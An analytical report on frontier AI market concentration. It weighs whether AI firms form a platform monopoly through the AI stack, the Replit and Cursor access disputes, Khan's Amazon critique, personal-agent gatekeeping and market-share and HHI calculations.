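# Frontier AI concentration as platform monopoly, and what antitrust can reach

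## The question and the antitrust ideas needed to answer it

Antitrust law limits how companies may gain and use power over markets. Lawyers, economists and officials disagree about how it applies to artificial intelligence, where a few firms design most of the advanced chips, own much of the computing power that others rent, and train the strongest models. Frontier firms train models at or near the best current capability; the main examples are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also sell finished products, often in competition with the businesses that rent their models. Some scholars see a repeat of the monopoly problem of Google, Amazon, Apple and Meta. Others think that control over machines that do mental work is a different kind of power, and still others see an ordinary competitive market.

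The software company Replit has dealt with most of these firms. Its customers describe an app in plain language and get back a working one. Replit paid to use Anthropic's model Claude, running on Google's cloud, to do the programming, according to Anthropic's undated customer story *Replit democratizes software development with Claude on Google Cloud's Vertex AI*, which quotes Replit's president calling Claude "by far the best model available". The Decoder's *Google Cloud enters multi-year partnership with Replit* reports that Google has also signed Replit to a multi-year deal that puts Google's models on Replit's service.

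Replit also has a phone app, and Apple decides which updates reach iPhones. In early 2026, Apple held back updates to Replit's app. The app displayed the programs it generated within the app itself, and Apple's rules bar apps from running code that changes what they do. Replit's app fell from first to third among free developer tools, and the company partly blamed the delay, according to MacRumors' *Apple Quietly Blocks Updates for Popular 'Vibe Coding' Apps [Updated]* (2026). Apple responded that it has no rule specifically against apps that generate programs.

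All three companies sell their own programming tools. Apple has Xcode. Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, and Google offers Antigravity, according to Brookings' *What happens when AI companies compete with their customers?* (2026). So Replit came to depend on three firms that also compete with it, at least at the edges. This is fairly common in business, and Brookings sees no harm in it as long as access stays open. But a firm in this position has a reason to give its rivals worse access than it gives itself.

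### The AI stack

The law professor Ganesh Sitaraman, in *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, divides the AI supply chain into four layers, together called the AI stack. The bottom layer is chips. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. The next layer is cloud computing. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate it, renting out warehouses of computers that other companies use to train and run their models.

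Models form the third layer. In early 2025, Sitaraman judged this layer more competitive than the two below it and named OpenAI, Meta, Google and Anthropic as its leaders. A year later, Brookings counted only Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as significant sellers to businesses. New firms still enter the market. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that Thinking Machines, the start-up of former OpenAI executive Mira Murati, released its first model in July 2026. The model is open-weight, which means anyone can download its trained parameters and run it on their own computers.

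Applications such as ChatGPT and Replit make up the top layer. The phones and app stores people use to reach them also belong there, as Replit's trouble with Apple shows.

Few of the large firms operate in only one layer. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud, trains the Gemini models and controls the main app store on Android phones. Cloud providers now sell models as well as run them. According to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026), OpenAI's revenue chief described its new partnership with Amazon as a "scaled distribution channel". OpenAI also complained that Microsoft, its early investor, had held it back. Firms also buy companies in the layers above them. SpaceX, which owns the Grok models, acquired the coding app Cursor for $60 billion, and Cursor's customers can now use Grok on every plan, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI to stop supplying models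 to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (2026).

### Size, market power and monopoly

A firm has market power if it can raise its price above the competitive level, or let quality slip, without losing so many customers that the change is unprofitable. Market power is different from size, and the only pharmacy in a remote town may have more of it than a vast grocery chain with three rivals on every high street. Anthropic's annualized revenue grew fivefold in five months in 2026, to nearly $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *The AI industry's platform trap*, but that growth doesn't show whether Anthropic could raise its prices by a tenth and keep its customers. Monopoly power is a stronger and more lasting form of market power that lets a firm raise price, cut quality or exclude rivals without losing the market.

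To calculate market shares, a court must first decide which products count as substitutes. This step, called market definition, often decides the case. Epic Games, the maker of Fortnite, sued both Apple and Google over their app stores. In the Apple case, the judge defined the market as mobile game transactions and found no monopoly. In the Google case, the jury defined it as app transactions on Android and found for Epic. American Affairs' *Antitrust in the Digital Age* attributes the opposite results largely to those two definitions. The first market included games sold on Android phones, so Apple had a large competitor in it, while the second covered only Android.

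An AI company's share also depends on how the market is defined. Brookings cites an estimate by Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, that Anthropic had 40 percent of the business market for models at the end of 2025. Among AI coding tools, Claude Code, Cursor and Microsoft's GitHub Copilot together had a bit over 70 percent, split roughly equally, so Anthropic's share was closer to a quarter. If the right market is all the ways of getting a program written, including human programmers, its share is smaller still.

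Some markets tend toward one seller even if nobody misbehaves. One cause is a network effect, where a product becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. App stores have strong network effects because apps attract buyers and buyers attract developers. The effect is less obvious for AI models. A chatbot's answers don't improve for existing users just because someone new signs up, though they may if the firm trains its next model on what the new user types.

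Cost is another cause. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply at a lower total cost than two or more could. If training a model costs $10 billion and serving every customer costs another $2 billion, one firm can supply the market for $12 billion. Two firms, each with its own model and half the customers, would need $22 billion. If training instead costs $2 billion and serving costs $10 billion, a second firm raises the total only from $12 billion to $14 billion, which may be worth paying to give customers a choice. Sitaraman and Narechania, in *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, argue that machine learning has the characteristics of a natural monopoly. Yet several firms have paid to train frontier models and stayed in business, so either the market is big enough for all of them or some have yet to be forced out.

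Foreclosure means shutting rivals out by denying them an input, a customer or a route to market. Apple's hold on Replit's updates involved a route to market. OpenAI's decision of August 28, 2026 to stop supplying models to Cursor, with a proposed shutoff date of November 12, involved an input. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) gives distrust as the reason, because Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had admitted under oath that his AI company xAI broke OpenAI's terms of service. OpenAI also sells Codex, a direct rival to Cursor, and outsiders can't tell from the refusal alone whether the motive was distrust or shutting out a rival.

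A firm's motive for refusing to supply a rival matters less here than the rival's alternatives, because a refusal can ruin the rival only if it has no other supplier. Brookings argues that app makers do have other suppliers, since the other frontier firms sell comparable models and Chinese open-weight models cost far less. That would change if the American firms all shut out competing apps at once and the open-weight models fell too far behind to replace the American ones.

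Monopoly itself is not illegal in the US. The Sherman Act of 1890, the country's main antitrust statute, makes it illegal to monopolize, which courts read as gaining or keeping monopoly power by improper means. A company may win the whole market because it built the best product, and punishing it for that would give every firm a reason to compete less hard. A monopolist's high profits also attract challengers, but until one arrives, it can legally keep charging monopoly prices as long as it doesn't use improper means to protect its position. A company in Replit's position may therefore depend on a powerful supplier without that dependence itself being a violation.

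### Two views of what antitrust is for

The consumer welfare standard is the view that antitrust should judge conduct by its effect on buyers, mainly through price, output and quality. Robert Bork, a legal scholar and later a federal judge, argued for it in *The Antitrust Paradox* (1978), drawing on the free-market economics of the Chicago school, and American courts have followed it since the late 1970s. Its supporters value competition because it benefits buyers. If one firm offers a better product than two firms would at the same price, they see no reason for a court to intervene, even if a competitor went out of business. They also think judges can assess effects on buyers with some rigor but have no comparable way to measure a company's political influence. American Affairs, which favors the standard, cites an appeals court that looked beyond price and counted lower quality and less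 innovation as harms, though it concedes that courts too often consider only price.

Neo-Brandeisians, named after the Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, want antitrust to limit concentrated private power, including its political effects. They believe Congress meant the antitrust laws to protect people as workers, producers, entrepreneurs and citizens, and that the courts later narrowed that purpose to protecting consumers. They often quote Senator John Sherman, the 1890 act's sponsor, who said that a people unwilling to endure a king in politics should not endure one over "the necessaries of life". A firm that can dictate terms to a whole trade worries them even while its prices are low, because its rivals may be gone by the time harm to buyers is measurable. So they look first at how a market is structured and whether newcomers can enter it. American Affairs describes this as a belief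 that a large company is always a threat, but in the passage it quotes, Lina Khan, the school's best-known member and a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, called for "competitive markets", which can include large companies.

Suppose Anthropic refused to supply its models to an app maker like Replit, and Claude Code was cheaper and better than the app maker's product. A follower of Bork would ask whether people who need software now pay more or get worse programs, and would probably not pursue the matter if they don't. A neo-Brandeisian would ask why one company gets to decide whether its competitors can have an input they depend on.

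### Three positions and two questions

Some argue that AI is another case of platform monopoly. A platform is a service that other businesses must use to reach customers, often run by a firm that also competes with them. Sitaraman and Narechania expect the same abuses seen on earlier platforms: high prices, better terms for the owner's products, refusals to supply, copying, and fees that make it costly to leave. The Decoder likens the frontier firms to Microsoft and Google, which favored their own apps and which courts later found to be illegal monopolists. But an app store is a route to customers, whereas a rented model is closer to an ingredient, which a company can change without asking its customers to move.

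A second position holds that frontier AI concentration is a new kind of power. Cognitive labor is mental work of the kind people are paid for, here done by AI systems across many occupations. On this view, a firm that controlled the best cognitive labor could enter law, finance, drug design or chip design, whereas a search monopolist controls only search. The firm might not need to sell that labor, because it could use its own models for its own work, which is called internal deployment. Market shares count sales, so they would not include this use.

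A lab with a narrow lead may do best to keep its strongest models for its own products, according to Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell*. The Decoder reports that in April 2026 the investor Martin Casado predicted that only the model makers would have the most powerful models. Casado sits on Cursor's board, so he has an interest in the matter. Both are forecasts about what firms will sell. It takes a further argument to show that withholding a model gives a lab a different kind of power than a manufacturer gets by keeping its best machine for its own factory.

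The third position is that the market is competitive and needs no special treatment. Its defenders can point to falling prices, which Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* treats as a serious problem for the frontier firms, and to growing demand for open-weight models from companies that want something cheaper. They can also cite fast followers, firms that match a leading model some months later, usually at much lower cost. OpenAI once had the largest share of business customers but lost that lead to Anthropic. But the same Menlo Ventures estimate gave three firms almost 90 percent of that market. Brookings accepts that the market is both competitive and concentrated, and calls the model makers oligopolists (a few sellers who dominate a market) producing a commodity. Three firms could hold the same combined share whether they competed hard on price or settled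 into not competing.

Whether this is power, and what kind, is a question of diagnosis. It is separate from the question of remedy, which is whether antitrust could reach it. Brookings, for example, finds a genuine risk that model makers will cut off competing apps, but expects little help from current US antitrust law, under which even a monopolist may often refuse to deal with a rival. Sitaraman and Narechania also see dangerous concentration, but most of the tools they recommend are ex ante rules, which bind a firm in advance without proof of a past violation. Conversely, someone who thinks the model market is thriving can still want the government to sue over a particular merger or exclusive contract.

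The first part of the report presents the strongest case for treating frontier AI concentration as a platform monopoly, then tests it against market shares, the durability of a lead, the firms' conduct, the peculiarities of cognitive labor, and the effects on wages and prices. The second part covers remedies, including what existing antitrust law can reach, which ex ante rules could cover the rest, and whether more competition would make it harder for the firms to cooperate on safety.

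## The case that this is platform monopoly again

### Khan's argument about Amazon

Those who see frontier AI as another platform monopoly reason mostly from familiar companies, and Amazon is the most familiar. In *Amazon's Antitrust Paradox*, Khan (2016) asked how a company that kept cutting prices could still threaten competition. Amazon reported losses for its first seven years and ran up $2 billion in debt. Even its best annual profit was less than 1 percent of sales. Yet investors priced its shares at more than 900 times earnings, and by some estimates it accounted for 46 percent of online shopping.

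Predatory pricing means selling below cost until competitors leave, then raising prices. Courts had long doubted that a company would try this, because the losses are certain and come first, while the reward depends on nobody new entering once prices rise. American courts therefore require evidence that the company could recoup its losses. Khan replied that losses do a company little harm when its investors reward growth over profit. Amazon's share price kept rising while it lost money, and a rival without such patient investors would run out of cash first.

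Khan's example is baby products. Amazon sold them steeply below cost while competing with Quidsi, the owner of Diapers.com, then bought Quidsi and later cut back its discounts. Under the courts' theory, the higher prices should have attracted a new competitor, but Khan found no real one. This is good evidence that online retail was harder to enter than judges assumed, but it doesn't show that Amazon ever earned back its losses on diapers, which a court would want to see.

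The rest of Khan's argument concerns a company that competes with the businesses it serves. Amazon bought so much shipping from UPS and FedEx that it could demand large discounts, by some estimates 70 percent off regular prices. The delivery companies tried to make up the money by charging independent sellers more. Amazon then offered those sellers its own delivery service, which was cheaper because of its discounts, even though UPS or FedEx often still carried the parcel. Sellers who signed up also had a better chance of ranking high in Amazon's search results. So Amazon's competitors paid Amazon to deliver their goods, and Amazon could use what it learned about their businesses to compete against them.

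Robert Bork thought most worries of this kind were mistaken. Suppose customers will pay $100 for an AI coding service, and any app maker must spend $20 to turn a rented model into that service. A company with the only good model can charge app makers $80 for it. If it shut them out and ran the service itself, it would collect $100, spend $20 and keep the same $80. On this reasoning, which economists call the single monopoly profit theorem, a monopolist moves into a second market only if it can do the work more cheaply than the companies already there. But the argument fails if an app maker might train a good model of its own, because shutting it out then protects the $80. Khan notes that Bork himself accused Microsoft of extending its power from one market to another when he consulted for its rival Netscape. He returned to his old view in an article that Google commissioned.

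In 2020, the majority staff of the House antitrust subcommittee applied similar reasoning to Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google. Khan worked on the sixteen-month investigation. The staff concluded that each company controlled a channel that other businesses needed, and used that control to charge high fees, dictate terms and gather information about competitors. They also examined cloud computing, which most AI companies now depend on.

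### Five practices and their AI counterparts

Five practices recur in complaints about the older platforms. Each has an AI counterpart, though some match only loosely.

| Practice | Earlier platform | AI counterpart | Weak point in the match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing below cost | Clouds give start-ups free credits, and leaving later is expensive | OpenAI lost money on a $200-a-month subscription | Several rich firms can afford losses at once |
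| Self-preferencing, or favoring one's own products | Google ranked its own shopping service above rivals | Google's assistant may get better access to Android than rival assistants | The power comes from Android, not from the model |
| Using dependents' data | Amazon's cloud arm copied products that ran on it, several firms complained | A model maker can see how apps use its model | Contracts often limit what it may do with the data |
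| Paid default placement | Google paid to be the standard search engine on phones and browsers | Google paid Samsung to preinstall Gemini | ChatGPT grew without being a phone's default |
| Buying young rivals | Facebook bought Instagram and WhatsApp | Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a young model maker | OpenAI and Anthropic stayed independent |

Pricing is the hardest of the five to judge. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in January 2025 that the company was losing money on its most expensive subscription because people used it more than expected. That sounds like a miscalculation rather than a plan to drive out rivals. An overall loss also doesn't prove that prices are below cost. A firm that spends $10 billion on training reports a $6 billion loss even if it takes in $4 billion more from customers than it costs to serve them.

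Khan's mechanism also works best when only one company has patient investors. Google and Microsoft can cover losses from their other businesses, while OpenAI and Anthropic have raised enormous sums. A price war among them could drive out small start-ups and still leave nobody able to raise prices afterwards. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, think the losses may be worth taking anyway, because customers who have built their products on one cloud or model will find it costly to leave. They cite an estimate by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz that the top fifty public software companies could add about $100 billion to their market value by running their own computers. Most stay with the cloud providers, partly because moving is difficult.

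Self-preferencing is a closer match, at least on phones. The EU's Digital Markets Act requires large platforms designated as gatekeepers to let rivals use an operating system's features on the same terms as the gatekeeper's own services. In April 2026, the European Commission drafted measures that apply this duty to AI services on Android for the first time, according to the think tank Bruegel (2026). Here an old platform may be protecting its own assistant, as the platform-monopoly view predicts.

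Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that model makers might favor themselves too, by charging outside developers more than their own app divisions or giving their own apps early access to better models. But an app maker can switch models, whereas an online seller who leaves Amazon loses access to Amazon's shoppers.

The concern about data is that a model maker can learn which of its customers' ideas are worth copying. It processes every request an app sends it, so it can see which uses are growing. OpenAI and Anthropic promise not to train on business customers' data by default, but they could keep that promise and still notice which customers are growing fastest. A supplier can also see that coding tools are popular without any private data. Suppliers worry about being copied too. Narechania and Sitaraman report that Microsoft threatened to cut off search companies that used its licensed search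 data to train their own AI.

A federal judge ruled in 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its search monopoly, partly through default deals that cost it $26.3 billion in 2021. Those deals were valuable because most people never change a default. In 2025, a Google executive testified that the company was also paying Samsung to preinstall the Gemini app. Defaults have mattered less for chatbots so far, since hundreds of millions of people sought out ChatGPT when it wasn't the default on any phone. They may matter more for assistants that need access to a phone's messages, calendar and payments.

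Acquisitions fit the comparison least well. Facebook bought two fast-growing rivals outright, yet in 2025 a judge rejected the government's claim that its parent company, Meta, still held a monopoly. In AI, the older platforms took stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic but left them to run themselves. SpaceX did buy Cursor, but Cursor was mainly a customer of model makers, so the deal looks more like Amazon's move into delivery than Facebook's purchase of Instagram. The effect on start-ups that nobody has founded yet is harder to see. Narechania and Sitaraman describe a "kill zone" where investors won't fund a company because a dominant firm could copy it, or buy it before it becomes valuable.

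### The diagnosis layer by layer

Narechania and Sitaraman argue that the structure of the AI stack makes these abuses likely. Their figures date mostly from 2021 to 2023. Nvidia then had between 80 and 95 percent of the market for the graphics processors used in AI. TSMC had 58.5 percent of contract chip manufacturing, and Samsung was second with 15.8 percent. ASML's chip-printing machines cost up to $200 million each.

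Amazon has an estimated 30 to 40 percent of the cloud computing market and Microsoft about 20 percent, with Google further behind. Data centers are expensive to build, which keeps new companies out, and customers find it hard to leave. A business that changes clouds may have to rework its software, hire people who know the new system and pay an "egress fee" to take its own data with it. Some businesses said that even a 20 percent discount wouldn't persuade them to move.

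They divide the model layer into data, the models themselves, and the means of accessing them. Good data can be costly to buy and clean, and training needs huge amounts of computing. They therefore expect each broad use, such as text or images, to have only one or a few foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. They cite reports that a training run for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost $10 million to $12 million, and that this was already more than many start-ups could afford. Costs have risen enormously since then, as they expected, but several firms have kept paying. The application layer looks livelier, with new products appearing all the time, but its companies still rely on the few suppliers below them.

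Besides the familiar platform abuses, Narechania and Sitaraman name harms that don't require anyone to behave badly. One mistake at a large cloud company could shut down dozens of AI products at once. If doctors everywhere relied on a single diagnostic model, its errors would be repeated in every hospital. They also expect most of the profits to go to a small number of firms, executives and shareholders, and to a few rich countries.

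Much of this is a forecast from market structure, which they acknowledge fairly openly. They say it isn't obvious that ASML has abused its position. Their best evidence of actual favoritism comes from chips, where TSMC gave Apple priority during a shortage and Nvidia reportedly preferred not to send large shipments to companies trying to compete with it. They also accept that joining two layers in one company can improve the product, and compare the question to an old dispute over cable networks. Cable companies said they needed control of their wires to provide good internet service, while critics wanted competing providers to have access. The companies might have been right, but they also had a commercial reason to say so, and an outsider would struggle to tell the technical need from the commercial motive.

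The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, takes a similar view. According to its *The AI Supply Chain*, Federal Trade Commissioner Alvaro Bedoya said at a November 2023 event that big technology companies owned or controlled most of what it takes to dominate AI, from chips to the user interface. The institute held the event with the Open Markets Institute, an antimonopoly think tank.

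David Gray Widder, Sarah West and Meredith Whittaker, the last two of whom have led AI Now, also doubt that open models solve the problem. In work quoted by Narechania and Sitaraman, they argue that a few very open systems exist, but that only companies with great resources can build AI from scratch or run it at large scale. An open-weight model frees its user from the model maker. The user still needs computers, but running a model takes far fewer than training one, and smaller clouds can supply them.

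### Personal agents as the next gateway

The newest version of the argument is about AI agents, which carry out tasks for people instead of only answering questions. The Open Markets Institute's *Same Gatekeepers, New Gateway* (2026) warns that agents could concentrate market and political power in a few companies. *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent* (Colville, 2026) sets out the reasoning. Since mid-2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, Microsoft and xAI have released personal agents for consumers. Each company hopes people will use its agent to shop, book holidays, follow the news and deal with the government.

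Someone whose AI agent buys the groceries no longer visits the supermarket's website. The supermarket then needs the agent to choose it, and the company that owns the agent can charge a commission on each sale or favor shops that pay for better treatment. That company may also know enough about the shopper to help set the highest price that person would accept. Apple and Google can already charge for access to customers through their app stores, but a successful agent would be an intermediary in far more of the economy.

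Colville thinks the old platforms have a head start because they can connect agents to products people already use. He counts 29 such products at Google, including Gmail, Maps and Android, and 18 at Microsoft. An agent that can read someone's email and calendar is more useful than one that can't, and a rival may be unable to get the same access.

The argument depends heavily on lock-in, and Colville agrees that the risks are lower when people can easily change agents. People can try several today, but after a few years an agent may hold a person's passwords, preferences and history, and changing it could feel like training a new secretary. In a July 2026 opinion, France's competition authority, the Autorité de la concurrence, urged companies to make their systems work together and let users take their data elsewhere, though it accused no company of breaking the law. PPC Land's *France flags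 lock-in risk* says the opinion describes how competing chatbots could turn into a gateway, and puts the combined share of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in AI agents at 84 percent.

An AI agent could also serve its owner at the user's expense. Sally Hubbard argues in the Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* that policymakers must either make agents work for their users or make sure users know when an agent is working for a corporation. More competition might not fix this, because ten agents that are free to use could compete for users and still all take money from hotels for recommending them.

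Bostoen and Krämer, in *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, distinguish the danger that the owner of an operating system shuts out rival agents from the danger that a powerful agent itself becomes the gatekeeper. Google could keep OpenAI's agent from using features of Android, for example, but OpenAI could also shut out shops if its agent became the way most people shop. The International Center for Law & Economics, a critic of the EU's approach, argues in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries* that the Digital Markets Act reflects an understanding of markets centered on Big Tech and may soon be out of date, though it grants that concerns about the older companies remain important.

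### Why low prices don't settle the matter

Neo-Brandeisians would object to a few companies controlling AI even if their products were cheap and excellent. Khan points out that American prices were steady or slowly falling in the years before Congress passed the Sherman Act. She argues that legislators who cared only about high prices could have singled out the industries where prices were high or rising. Instead they attacked the power of the trusts more broadly. Senator George Hoar called monopolies "a menace to republican institutions themselves". Bork found a concern for consumers in the same congressional debates, which contain enough speeches to support either reading.

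The political claim is that owners of very large companies can use their wealth to influence the government, and can also make decisions that affect everyone without asking it. Justice William O. Douglas wrote in a 1948 dissent about a steel merger, "Power that controls the economy should be in the hands of elected representatives". He accepted that private power might be used kindly, but still thought it should not exist.

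AI may add to this power. Narechania and Sitaraman worry that if people get their information from a few models, the models' owners can influence which subjects people hear about and how those subjects are presented. Colville adds that a company whose agents handle people's access to essential services could threaten to cut off that access. Either could happen even if subscription prices were low.

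Khan's test has five parts: barriers to entry, conflicts of interest, gatekeepers, control of data, and bargaining power. Size alone is not one of them, though critics often reduce the argument to a dislike of big companies or a wish to protect small shops. Douglas came close to the first, and some of the legislators Khan quotes wanted the second. Khan also argues on her opponents' terms, saying that buyers care about quality, variety and new products as well as price. She cites studies finding that the consumer welfare approach led to higher prices without clear gains in efficiency.

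Part of the political argument should appeal even to people who dislike regulation, because breaking up private power early could keep government smaller. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the Federal Trade Commission, warned in 1979 that if a few giant companies came to dominate the economy, the state would have to intervene in it more.

An official who relies on the political claim alone has no obvious point at which to act or stop, because nobody has found the market share at which concentration threatens self-government. Splitting up a company also might not reduce its industry's political influence. Narechania and Sitaraman cite research finding that trade associations, as well as individual companies, have an outsized influence on politics, so five smaller AI firms could lobby together.

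### The objection that the leaders are newcomers

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory, and former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft already had money, data and billions of users. If these five could extend their power into AI as easily as Amazon moved into delivery, they should be far ahead. But only Google is among the three firms behind the French figure of 84 percent, which counts against the claim that the old monopolists are simply taking over AI.

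Defenders of the platform-monopoly view reply that the newcomers depend on the older companies for capital, computing and distribution. Narechania and Sitaraman cite commentators who credited GPT-3 partly to OpenAI's ample money and the supercomputer it developed with Microsoft. In their view, Microsoft's investment in OpenAI gives Microsoft a position in every layer of the stack. Anthropic has taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google and rents computing power from both. Both newcomers must go through Apple or Google to reach people on their phones. This dependence could deepen if investors lose enthusiasm. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that a collapse like those in railroad history could let dominant firms absorb their rivals.

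This reply shows what the newcomers need from their suppliers, but it is weaker evidence of what those suppliers can make them do. OpenAI complained that Microsoft had held it back, then partnered with Amazon, as a customer with a choice would. Cloud companies also want good models to offer their customers, so they would lose something by driving a model maker away. Dependence is more worrying where there are only one or two suppliers, as with ASML's machines and phone operating systems.

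The reply also changes who the monopolist is supposed to be. In the reply, OpenAI and Anthropic are dependents, much like Replit, while in the argument about agents they are future gatekeepers. They could be both, since a company can pay too much to its cloud supplier and then overcharge the apps that rely on its models. But an official would need to know which problem to address, because opening Android to rival agents would help OpenAI and do nothing for a shop that had to pay OpenAI's commission.

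The newcomers' success also does not prove that later start-ups will have the same chance. Google and Facebook were start-ups when they beat Yahoo and MySpace, and they then dominated search and social networking for more than a decade.

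## Defining the markets and measuring concentration in each

Whether OpenAI or Anthropic already has that kind of dominance depends first on what else their customers could buy. Competition agencies treat market shares as indirect evidence of power, and in many countries the law requires agencies to determine those shares, according to the International Competition Network's *Topics on Assessment of Dominance in Digital Markets* (2024).

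### The hypothetical monopolist test

Antitrust agencies usually decide which products belong in a market by using the hypothetical monopolist test. An agency starts with a narrow group of products, such as the strongest closed models (those whose makers don't release the trained parameters), and imagines that one company sells all of them. If that company would make more money by raising the price about 5 percent and keeping it there, the group is a market. If too many customers would leave, the agency adds the closest substitute, perhaps open-weight models, and repeats the test.

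Suppose the imaginary monopolist has 100 customers who each pay $100 a month and cost $40 to serve. It earns $6,000 a month. If it raises the price to $105, it earns $65 per customer, so it must keep at least 93 of them to earn more than before. If eight would leave for open-weight models, the increase would lose money, so those models belong in the market. Customers who move from Anthropic to OpenAI don't count as lost, because the monopolist owns both.

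The less it costs to serve a customer, the fewer customers need to leave to make the price increase unprofitable. If that cost were $10 instead of $40, losing six would be enough. Software markets can therefore be defined very broadly, though a company that charges $100 for something that costs it $10 probably has customers who don't leave easily.

The 5 percent price-increase test doesn't work for a free chatbot, because 5 percent of zero is zero. An agency can instead ask whether users would accept lower quality, an approach that Hovenkamp (2026) considers promising in *Assessing Antitrust Market Power for Digital Products*. But someone must still decide what counts as a 5 percent decline in quality. A cut to the free message limit is easy to measure, but it is hard to measure whether answers have become slightly less careful.

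Paid models raise a different problem, because their prices are falling so fast that a 5 percent increase could go unnoticed. The OECD's June 2026 brief, *Artificial Intelligence markets*, reports that the quality-adjusted price of using language models fell by nearly 80 percent between January 2024 and April 2026, or roughly half each year. If competition would have halved prices over a year, a monopolist could cut its price by 47.5 percent and still end the year charging 5 percent more than the competitive price.

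A model's price is hard to state because developers usually pay per token, a piece of text often shorter than a word, and models need different numbers of tokens for the same job. If one model costs $10 per million tokens and uses two million to repair a program, the repair costs $20. A model that costs $15 per million but needs only one million tokens does the same repair for $15. The OECD warns that AI agents use far more tokens per task, so the cost of a task can rise while the price per token falls.

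The starting price can also mislead. In a 1956 case about cellophane, the US Supreme Court counted other wrapping materials in the market because du Pont's customers would have switched to them if cellophane had cost more. But any monopolist raises its price until customers are close to leaving, so their readiness to leave at that price doesn't show that the company lacks market power. AI may have the opposite problem. If OpenAI sells a subscription at a loss, customers might accept a 5 percent increase even though rival products are nearly as good, and the agency would define the market too narrowly.

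Evidence of what customers actually do avoids some of this. OpenRouter lets developers use many companies' models through one connection and switch among them easily. According to MIT Sloan, the researchers Nagle and Yue calculated that OpenRouter's users could cut their costs by more than 70 percent by replacing closed models with open ones that score better on benchmarks. Customers who pass up a 70 percent saving are unlikely to leave over a 5 percent price increase, which suggests that closed models are a market of their own.

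But developers have been using open-weight models more. *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* (Tunguz, 2026) reports that by June 2026 these models accounted for 69.1 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter that came from named models. That looks like evidence for defining the market more broadly. The evidence would be stronger if we knew that the growth came from customers leaving closed models, because some of it may be new work that nobody would have paid Anthropic's prices to do.

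### The HHI and an illustrative merger

Once a market has boundaries, agencies often summarize its concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, or HHI. They square each firm's percentage share and add up the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 10,000 on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. The index squares each firm's market share, which gives large firms extra weight, so a firm with 40 percent of the market adds sixteen times as much to the score as a firm with 10 percent.

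Under the 2023 US Merger Guidelines, a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) above 1,800 is highly concentrated. The agencies presume that a merger is harmful if it leaves the market above that level and raises the HHI by more than 100 points, although the companies can try to prove otherwise. A merger between firms with shares of a and b percent raises the HHI by 2ab points, so a firm with 10 percent that buys one with 5 percent raises it by exactly 100.

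The shares below are invented. Four frontier firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10 percent of a market, and the two smallest want to merge. In the second and third rows, the market also includes open-weight suppliers with 5 percent each.

| Illustrative market | Frontier firms' shares (%) | HHI before | Added by the merger | HHI after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier firms only | 40, 30, 20, 10 | 3,000 | 400 | 3,400 |
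| With six open-weight suppliers | 28, 21, 14, 7 | 1,620 | 196 | 1,816 |
| With eight open-weight suppliers | 24, 18, 12, 6 | 1,280 | 144 | 1,424 |

Adding six suppliers takes the market from highly concentrated to well below that threshold. The merger is still suspect, but only because it raises the total to 16 points above the threshold. With eight suppliers, it is no longer suspect. An agency could move from the second row to the third by deciding that two slightly weaker models are good enough to count as substitutes, and reasonable engineers could disagree about that.

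The HHI is mainly a tool for reviewing mergers. In a monopolization case, a court looks at the defendant's market share, and American courts seldom find monopoly power when that share is below half. The leading firm in this example would probably not be found to have monopoly power under any of the three market definitions.

Firms with equal market shares can also have unequal market power. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Market Power and Market Share in Antitrust Cases*, explains that a firm's power depends partly on how quickly its rivals can increase output. If a model maker with 40 percent of the market raises its price, rivals with idle computers can take its customers, but rivals already short of chips will have to turn many of them away.

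### Current shares in each layer

The OECD finds that data on model makers' market shares are difficult to obtain, and its June 2026 brief still relies on 2023 shares for chips and cloud computing. The table combines the OECD's figures with Tunguz's and with two estimates already mentioned, one from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and one from the French competition authority's opinion. The HHI column gives the lowest value consistent with each share, treating firms as equal in size where only their combined share is known.

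| Layer | Share | Date | Lowest possible HHI | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips | Nvidia had 90% of graphics processors (OECD) | 2023 | 8,100 | Other kinds of AI chip, including Google's |
| Cloud computing | The three largest firms had 74% (OECD) | 2023 | 1,825 | Data centers that firms run for themselves |
| Models sold to businesses | Three firms had almost 90%, with Anthropic at 40% (Menlo Ventures) | End of 2025 | About 2,700 | Consumers |
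| Models on OpenRouter, by tokens | Open-weight models had 69.1% (Tunguz) | June 2026 | Unknown | Customers who buy directly from a model maker |
| AI agents | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had 84% (French authority) | July 2026 | 2,352 | How the three divide their share |

Every layer with enough data for a calculation has an HHI above 1,800, so the claim that AI is concentrated holds even if the exact shares are quite uncertain. The cloud figure is only just above that threshold, and it covers ordinary business computing as well as AI. The chip figure is well above it, and even if Nvidia's share fell from 90 to 50 percent, Nvidia alone would still contribute 2,500 points.

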